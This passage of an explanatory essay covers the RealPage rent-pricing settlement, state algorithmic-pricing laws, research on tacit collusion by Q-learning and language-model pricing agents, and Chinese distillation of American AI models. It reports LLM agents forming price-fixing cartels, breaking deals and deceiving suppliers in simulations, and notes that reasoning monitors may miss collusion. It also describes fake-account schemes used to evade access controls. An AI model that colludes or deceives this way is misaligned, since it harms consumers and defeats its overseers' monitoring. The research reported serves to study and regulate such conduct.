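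A federal court in North Carolina must find that the settlement is in the public interest before making it a binding judgment. The public had 60 days to comment and submitted eight comments. The department stood by the terms in its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (Federal Register, 2026).

The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group that favors strong enforcement, asked in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how the settlement's terms would stop RealPage from "coordinating the exchange of data and setting common pricing rules". It also asked how much landlord-entered data RealPage could still use at runtime. Common Dreams' *RealPage Sues New York* called the settlement "corporate-friendly" and quoted an antitrust advocate who called it "BS".

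The critics are right that the settlement approves a version of the practice. Competitors may still give confidential leases to one company, which trains a model on them and sells the model's advice to all of them. In effect, the restriction on a lease record ends once the record is a year old and has been used in training. The department argues that most leases last a year, so old records are a poor guide to what a rival charges today. That seems correct, but a model can still learn from old leases how many tenants leave when every landlord raises rents by 5%, and that knowledge is still useful after 12 months. Mekki warned of something close to this in 2023.

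The limit on geography partly addresses this objection, since a new model could learn only national patterns, not those in Atlanta. The terms on auto-accept and price cuts may help renters more than either data rule, because they make it easier for a landlord to undercut its neighbors.

### Renters and states

The renters' cases went before a federal judge in Tennessee, who gave preliminary approval in November 2025 to 26 settlements with landlords, worth $141.8 million in total. Eleven more landlords agreed to pay $218 million in settlements disclosed in May 2026, including $56 million from Equity Residential and $53 million from Camden. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in all. The landlords also agreed to stop giving RealPage confidential data for use in its recommendations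 to competitors.

The settlement covers people who rented from a landlord at a property licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. The fund is less than a tenth of what the White House economists thought renters had overpaid in 2023 alone. On Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate, it would cover three to four months of overcharges. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case at trial can collect three times their losses, so the renters' lawyers either saw a serious risk of losing or thought the overcharge was much smaller than these estimates.

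State governments have continued their own cases. The landlord LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million and agreed to cooperate against RealPage (Insurance Journal, *California AG Announces $7M Settlement with Property Manager in Algorithmic Rent Scheme*). RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, but the states disagree (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In Tennessee, the judge held that the renters' settlements prevent five other attorneys general from claiming damages on behalf of their residents, though they can still seek fines and court orders (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

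### When sharing a program is not enough

Hotel guests lost a similar case, Gibson v. Cendyn, over room prices on the Las Vegas Strip. They complained that competing hotels had licensed the same pricing software from Cendyn. The trial court dismissed their claim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over about ten years and did not have to accept its recommendations, and because the guests had not plausibly alleged that the hotels received prices calculated from each other's confidential data.

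On appeal the guests dropped that claim and argued that the licenses themselves, taken together, restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in August 2025 because a license to use a program does not limit what a hotel may charge, and competitors can buy the same service without agreeing on anything. The court refused to rehear the case that November (Schaeffer, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Collusion*).

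The conduct in Gibson passes the Bob test fairly easily. Bob may advise every hotel on the Strip if he bases each hotel's advice only on its own records and public room rates. RealPage differs because its software used confidential data, which the landlords allegedly agreed to pool. But under the settlement, RealPage's live recommendations will also use only a landlord's own data and public information. The main remaining difference from Cendyn's program, as the court understood that program, is the training data.

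Evidence about the code can decide such a case. Renters also sued Yardi, another maker of rent software. In 2024 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that the arrangement would be illegal per se if the allegations were true, whereas the judge in Tennessee had chosen the rule of reason for RealPage. A California state court then examined Yardi's source code and ruled for the company. The plaintiffs had accused the program of pooling its users' confidential data, but the court accepted that it could not do so, as Schaeffer and colleagues explain. Two programs may recommend similar rents for the same building, so only an inspection of their inputs will show whether either uses a rival's leases.

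Lawyers are already relying on Gibson in other industries. Companies that rent out construction equipment cited it when they asked a court in Illinois to dismiss a case over Rouse, a data service. They say Rouse gives customers price ranges based on old, combined data rather than specific prices they have to accept.

### California and New York change the rules

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms". It defines these as any method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence a price or other commercial term. The definition is not limited to software or to confidential data.

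California's AB 325 restricts common pricing algorithms without banning them. It forbids people to use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was probably illegal already, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommended price. The coercion ban matters more because it can apply even when nobody proves an agreement among competitors. The law also makes it easier to get a case past its first stage, because plaintiffs under California's antitrust statute no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions, though they must still plausibly allege an agreement.

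New York went further for housing. Its law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, forbids landlords to set rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function", which roughly means collecting information on rents or leases from more than one landlord, analyzing it, and recommending what to charge. Albertson and colleagues note that the law applies whether or not the information is public. Cendyn's method could therefore be illegal in New York if applied to apartments. This is close to a lineage test, because the data behind a recommendation can make a rent unlawful even without a separate agreement between landlords.

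RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that a recommended rent is advice protected by the First Amendment. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls New York's law the "Rent Advice Statute". The state's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that RealPage was trying to undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech, as May (2026) reports in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*.

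On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision. She held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them, according to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*. Governments can restrict commercial speech more easily than political speech, but the restriction must reasonably fit its purpose, and she thought RealPage would probably show that this one did not. She said it was a "close call" and that RealPage was only "marginally" likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York has asked her to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage has urged her to stand by the ruling.

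Both sides can use the Bob test here. If Bob reads advertisements and tells a landlord what to charge, he is giving advice, and a law against following it looks like a restriction on speech. But if he runs a price-fixing scheme, doing it by talking is no defense, because courts have long let governments punish speech that forms part of an illegal agreement. New York made its law easier to enforce by not requiring proof of an agreement, but this weakened the state's best reply to the First Amendment claim. Including public data probably weakened its position further, since it extends the law to software that resembles Bob the adviser.

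Many city laws are narrower. San Francisco, San Diego and Minneapolis restrict only software that uses competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). RealPage also challenged Berkeley's ban on free-speech grounds but dropped the case in January 2026, without a ruling on whether a city law can survive such a challenge.

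Tenants began suing under these laws in the summer of 2026. In San Francisco the penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and each month of use in each apartment may count separately. A landlord who used banned software for a year in a 200-apartment building could owe as much as

200 × 12 × $1,000 = $2.4 million,

without any proof that it conspired with another landlord. Many landlords have already switched to versions of the software that leave out competitors' confidential data, so these cases may depend on when each building made the change. Morgan Lewis advises landlords to keep records, building by building, of which data produced the recommendations and when the software stopped using it.

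## Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Pricing software can keep prices high without confidential data, just by reacting to competitors' public prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Two gas stations across the road from each other can do this without software, because neither gains much by cutting its price if each expects the other to match the cut within the hour. Many sellers now let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015.

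### When holding the price pays

Suppose two sellers charge the same high price and share a weekly profit of 10, so each gets 5. If one of them undercuts the other slightly, it wins the whole 10 for a week. The other then retaliates, and from that point neither makes any profit. Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor d, which is what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to the seller today. Holding the price is worth

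5 + 5d + 5d² + … = 5/(1 − d),

and undercutting is worth 10. Holding therefore pays when 5/(1 − d) ≥ 10, which means that d must be at least 0.5.

With four sellers, each gets only 2.5 from holding, so d must be at least 0.75. Slow retaliation also makes undercutting more attractive. If the rival takes two weeks to react, the undercutter collects 10 + 10d, and with two sellers, d must be at least about 0.71. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that software can shorten this delay to minutes.

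Almost any business values next week's profit at more than 75% of this week's, so the arithmetic rarely prevents collusion. Settling on a price and a response to cheating without talking is harder. Calvano and colleagues quote a review of laboratory experiments in which people often managed this with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more, although some later experiments found more coordination.

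### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs would find such strategies by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with a number, Q, for each action in each situation, estimating the total discounted profit that will follow. In the main experiment, a situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period, and an action was one of 15 possible prices, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

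After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + d × best Q in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate. Calvano and colleagues mostly used α = 0.15 and d = 0.95. With that d, sharing the market forever in the example above is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. Suppose the cells for holding and undercutting both start at 100. Holding earns 5 and leads back to the same situation, so its cell stays at 100. Undercutting earns 10, but if the rival's response makes the next situation worth only 80, its cell falls to

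0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (10 + 0.95 × 80) = 97.9.

The program will now favor holding its price. But it can learn this only by trying undercutting, so it starts by choosing prices at random and gradually does so less often.

The programs had no information about demand, no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and nearly all continued until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result with

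Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if the two sellers acted as a monopoly. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It came out between 70% and 90%, and at 85% for the settings they studied most closely. With three sellers it was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

High profits do not prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. To check, the researchers waited until the prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In this market the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. When both programs had settled on 1.78, the other program responded to the forced cut by lowering its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually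 within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment work. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish anyone, charged close to the competitive price. When d was 0.35, too low for future punishment to matter much, Δ fell to 16%. This is good evidence that the high prices depended on retaliation.

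### Objections to the simulations

With middling settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down. A seller that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years, and would charge many random prices along the way. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier, and that companies can train their software in simulations before using it. But when they paired trained programs with unfamiliar partners, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original learning time. For a seller changing prices every five minutes, that could still mean several months of reduced profits.

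Some earlier results look more like incomplete learning than collusion. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning programs restricted their output, which raises prices, but programs without memory restricted it even more. Calvano and colleagues give stronger evidence of collusion because their programs played close to optimally. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was the best available reply to the other's, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. This matters in practice because a company would probably replace software that kept missing easy profits.

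The results also depend on how the programs and markets are designed. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that Q-learning programs can behave quite differently if they start out knowing that lower prices sell more. In Calvano and colleagues' tests, letting one seller enter and leave the market at random reduced Δ to less than 60% and made undercutting profitable in many cases. In Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues' *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, programs still learned to collude when they could not monitor each other perfectly, although weak demand could set off a price war. These experiments show that collusion can happen, but not how often it does.

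### German gas stations

Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. The aim was to help drivers find cheap fuel, but the data also lets a station's software monitor every competitor's prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the data to study what happened when pricing software became widely available in 2017.

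Stations do not announce when they start using such software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, say the team tracked how often each station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and the weather. If at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

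Adopters might have earned more anyway, for example because they had better managers. To deal with this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would. A brand's headquarters may subsidize software for all its stations, for reasons unrelated to any one manager or neighborhood. The method works only if the brand's decision affected margins through the software alone, not through another policy it introduced at the same time.

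Adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor had no such increase, which suggests that the software did more than predict demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) put the increase in two-station markets at 3.2 cents per liter and found that it began about a year after both stations had adopted. By then, stations were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

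The delay fits the idea that the programs had to learn, but they can't have learned the way Calvano and colleagues' programs did, because a year contains only about 105,000 five-minute periods. The programs also may not have been independent. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If neighboring stations shared a supplier, that supplier might have coordinated their prices, as the government alleged RealPage did. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not observe which software each station used.

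### Language models as pricing agents

A language model can set prices without special training, which largely removes the objection about time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of simulated market for 300 periods. Each copy received its costs, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximize the user's long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation, retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer.

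The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first added that the model should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second added a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". With the reminder, the average price near the end of the runs was 1.69, well above the competitive price of 1.47. With the first version, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to the maximum. The reminder changed the emphasis without adding information, because GPT-4's answers when asked already included the fact that lower prices sell more.

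The wording of instructions also affected profits in auctions. Bidders whose instructions stressed that lower bids bring higher profits kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value, while bidders whose instructions stressed that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

GPT-4's average price stayed at 1.69 when Fish and colleagues told it that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory, making the model less patient should prevent collusion, because a low d makes collusion unprofitable. With this instruction, GPT-4's notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as under the otherwise similar instructions.

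To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in completed runs and replaced the notes with a sentence. Prices rose by an average of 0.039 when the sentence was about avoiding price wars, and fell by 0.038 when it was about undercutting. Both replacements erased the model's other notes, so the erasure alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

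The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, when a seller charged 10 cents less, its competitor's next price was only about 1 cent lower on average. Under the other instructions, the response was a fifth as large. GPT-4 may have kept its prices up partly because its notes contained warnings about price wars, whether or not its competitor would have started one.

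In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions without the reminder. The average price was 1.79. Their profit figures imply a Δ of about 43%. This is roughly half of what the Q-learning programs reached, but GPT-5.2 took 300 periods instead of hundreds of thousands.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares nine model families on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level, and finds large differences between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median above 1 under both sets of instructions tested. GPT-5 had a median of 0.54 under one set and 0.36 under the other, more competitive set. Llama-3.1 8B, a much smaller model, sold below cost for most of its runs under the more competitive set. Language models can also divide up a market instead of raising a common price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment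 in which simulated companies run by language models came to specialize in different products without communicating.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that collusion weakens when one agent is more patient than the other. A difference in model size did not have this effect, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one to follow it. Telling the agents to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level and nearly down to cost, so a seller has little reason to add that instruction.

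### When the agents can write to each other

Fish and colleagues allowed communication only through prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which models operate competing vending machines and can email each other. In July 2026, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost each model $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models wrote under pseudonyms.

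In other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Some of the difference is because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents. Newer models do not always collude more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models, though all three deceived their suppliers. They played only four games against each other, which is too few to rule out collusion.

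*emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes similar behavior in auctions, where agents that could chat agreed on minimum prices and took turns at profitable trades without being prompted to. Scores for illegality were high in 75% of games with Grok 4, 51% with o3 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 4.

A legal case is much easier to make when there are emails. If an employee proposed a minimum price to a competitor and the competitor accepted, both companies would be in serious trouble, and it is hard to see why using an AI agent should excuse them. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

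### No agreement, no violation

Competition law is much harder to apply to agents that only watch each other's prices. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not violate competition law in most countries, even if the result is tacit collusion. The Sherman Act requires an agreement, and Calvano and colleagues observe that their programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". California's AB 325 covers many pricing tools but prohibits them only when they are used as part of an illegal agreement or to coerce someone.

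Regulators have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought people could rarely sustain it, and partly because it is hard to remedy. The experiments weaken the first reason, but the second still applies. A judge can order two gas stations to stop discussing prices, but can't sensibly order one to ignore the other's posted prices.

One proposal is to hold a seller liable if it could have foreseen that its software would keep prices high. This would remove the incentive to avoid knowing what the software does. But a small merchant may honestly not know. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. Whether prices stay high also depends on what competitors do. In the German markets with two stations, margins did not change until both stations had adopted the software, so a station could become liable because its neighbor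 bought it too.

Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested a milder approach in 2018. If evidence of harm grew, it said, the law might require a company accused of illegal conduct to prove that its algorithm had not contributed, and might also cover software suppliers. Shifting the burden of proof would help investigators who can't see inside a program, but only where the law already treats the conduct as illegal.

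Regulators could also test algorithms before sellers use them. Clark and Ershov suggest running them through simulated markets and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut already tests for this, and they propose that courts and agencies use such tests when they suspect collusion.

Testing pricing programs for collusion would be difficult. Q-learning programs lost most of their coordination when paired with a new partner, so a program might behave competitively in the laboratory and collude after a few months in a real market. A language model can pass with one set of instructions and fail with another, and *Faithful yet Collusive* argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning cannot detect collusion. Matching a competitor's price cut is also often ordinary competition. Shell introduced a price-matching policy at its German stations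 in 2015, before the software became widely available. A test would have to distinguish a seller that matches a cut to win customers from one that matches it to discourage further cuts.

Some economists, including Harrington and the Calvano group, would make it illegal for sellers to use pricing algorithms that regulators identify as promoting collusion. Investigators can read a pricing rule in a program's code, unlike one in a manager's head. This approach suits conventional software best, because no line of code in a language model contains its pricing rule. A ban on particular instructions to the model would have to cover phrases as innocent as a request not to undermine profitability.

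Testing could make the other two proposals more workable. A seller that keeps using a program after it fails a well-designed test can't easily claim it couldn't have foreseen high prices. Regulators could also ban programs for how they behave, without having to find a rule in the code.

### Whether this is laundering

"Laundering" does not describe a merchant who asks a language model only to maximize profit. Laundering requires restricted material or conduct, but the competitors' prices are public and there is no agreement for the software to hide. Two managers who matched each other's prices by hand without communicating would not have broken the law either. The merchant has not evaded the law, although the software makes lawful behavior easier to sustain, which may be a good reason to change the law.

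The charge becomes more plausible when a seller knows what the software will do. A company that wants to fix prices but is afraid to call its competitors might choose a program because it will produce the same prices. Automated tuning makes it harder to distinguish this company from an innocent merchant. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) studies tacit collusion when software optimizes the agents' instructions. A seller could use such a tool to find the most profitable wording without ever reading it or learning that it was profitable because competitors had stopped cutting their prices.

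## Training a new model on a restricted model's answers

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of ignoring these restrictions on a huge scale. They also say the resulting models owe much of their ability to the American ones and lack their safeguards. There is strong evidence that companies collected the answers, but much weaker evidence for the claims about ability and safeguards.

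### Probabilities and plain text

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained small models to match a larger model's probabilities, which carry more information than its final answer. Suppose a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. The two small numbers tell the student which mistakes are plausible. Training minimizes

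L = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ,

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ is the student's. A student that gives the three cities 60%, 30% and 10% has a loss of about 0.60. The loss reaches its minimum, about 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Hinton and his colleagues also softened both models' probabilities before comparing them, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. With T = 2, the teacher's 90%, 8% and 2% become 69%, 21% and 10%, so the unlikely words have more influence on the student.

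Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text. Outsiders therefore cannot use Hinton's method, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Instead they collect written answers and train the student to predict them:

L = −Σ log s(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁),

where x is the question and yₖ is the kth word of the teacher's answer. Each training step makes the student slightly more likely to write that answer to that question. A single answer of "Canberra" reveals nothing about Sydney. But someone who asked 100 times would get Sydney about eight times, and the average loss would approach Hinton's. Text can convey the same information as the probabilities, but it takes many more requests.

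Developers also have teacher models write practice problems or grade a student model's attempts. People often call all of this distillation, though a grade gives the student much less information than a worked answer.

### What the student does not receive

Account checks, monitoring and the programs that screen requests and answers all run outside Claude, so training a new model to imitate Claude's text cannot reproduce them.

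Claude's refusals, by contrast, are text, so a student model can learn them like any other text. But the loss covers only the questions in the training set. If the set contains a million programming questions and no dangerous ones, the student can reach the lowest possible loss without learning to refuse anything. Including refusals in the set would probably make the student refuse more often.

The student starts from its own developer's base model, which never had Claude's safeguards, so it is misleading to say that distillation "strips" safeguards from a model. How the student handles dangerous requests also depends on any safety training its developer adds.

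### What the American companies reported

In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect its models' outputs and using third-party routing services to get around its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Google's threat researchers described similar attempts against Gemini and said they had increased over the previous year.

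Anthropic gave the most detail, in a post of 23 February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. It attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the activity through IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also said that MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

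In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave far higher counts.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | What it reportedly sought |
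|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity skills |
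| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Improved versions of its own users' coding sessions |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | Coding and tool use |

These counts cover different periods, and not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice.

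Some developers may not have needed accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The terms of use are hard to enforce against a company that trains a model on purchased transcripts, because it may never have agreed to them.

The US government has largely adopted the companies' account. On 23 April, the White House accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation, as Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) notes. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six companies, adding StepFun to those Anthropic had accused. It said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. On 20 November, a joint report published by the House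 Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

### Replies and interests

DeepSeek's researchers said in 2025 that their reasoning model R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web data included AI-written text. They said this before the 2026 accusations, and their statement does not cover later models. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai treats the dispute as being about American power and describes an effort to keep access to frontier AI "aligned with America's own interests".

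Almost everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In a February post, it argued that distillation attacks make those limits look less effective than they are, and therefore strengthen the case for them. Among the doubters, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, helps build the open Olmo models, which rely heavily on AI-generated training data, and another prominent critic works at a company that distils other developers' models.

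The American companies trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. Just Security calls this the "hypocrisy question". It weakens any general claim that learning from someone's output is theft, though it does not excuse fake accounts or stolen credit cards.

The restrictions also vary by company. According to the same Taiwanese report, OpenAI and Google confirmed selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which US export rules allowed. Those subsidiaries could lawfully buy answers that Anthropic would have refused to sell them, though buying access does not give a customer the right to train a rival model.

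### How much ability comes from the teacher

The security agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Their advisory supports this mainly with the scale of the collection and long lists of teacher models. This evidence shows how much effort the companies put in, but not how much their models improved.

The lists also fit poorly with the models' release dates. They name GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The original R1, whose low reported cost caused most of the alarm, therefore can't have been trained on either model's answers. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions.

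Anthropic claims more specifically that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It published no figures for those gains and no comparison of Qwen trained with and without Claude's answers.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the best public attempt to estimate the benefit. It considers whether distillation could make up for a spending gap as large as the one in 2025, when Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. One piece of evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's answers to train several smaller Qwen models.

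| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student scores close to its teacher on MATH, but on AIME it gets little more than a third of the teacher's score. Anyone judging by MATH alone would greatly overestimate what distillation transferred. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broadly similar ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

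Such gains do not require much data. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated from the February figures that MiniMax and Moonshot together had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. He thought the collected data could meaningfully improve a model, but doubted that it was crucial to the Chinese companies' results.

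*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that a teacher's answers now mainly provide a good starting point, because most large gains come from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a developer cannot simply buy them from Claude. DeepSeek showed that the starting point is optional by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions. That version learned to reason, though it was somewhat erratic and less efficient to train.

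In February, Lambert reasonably dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but Anthropic's later figure for DeepSeek is about 80 times as large and covers only two weeks, which weakens his point about volume. His argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on these numbers. However, Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Zhipu also used Claude to grade answers, which can contribute to reinforcement learning too. Lambert replies in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such graders are messy and unlikely to provide a large boost.

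The security agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect as a teacher. Anthropic's September report provides little support for the agencies' claim. It describes Moonshot's traffic as going mostly to Opus, and the only attempt to extract data from Fable that it describes was Zhipu's.

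Part of the wider disagreement is about what it means to depend on distillation. The agencies describe what the companies did, while Beren considers what would happen if they had to stop. Beren argues that Chinese experts could write similar training data, as experts in the United States already do for American companies. Developers use Claude because it is cheaper and quicker than managing people, so a company can rely heavily on distillation even if it could pay experts to replace it.

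Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to restricted models would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with their own data. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, call for sanctions but concede that the amount of ability transferred is "unclear and disputed".

Distillation has therefore probably saved these companies a good deal of time and money, but no one has proved that it accounts for most of their models' ability. Epoch AI measures the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as trailing closed ones by about four months in 2026. This lag doesn't settle the question, because a company could trail its rivals either because it copied them or because it had fewer chips.

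### Answers that come back with a new license

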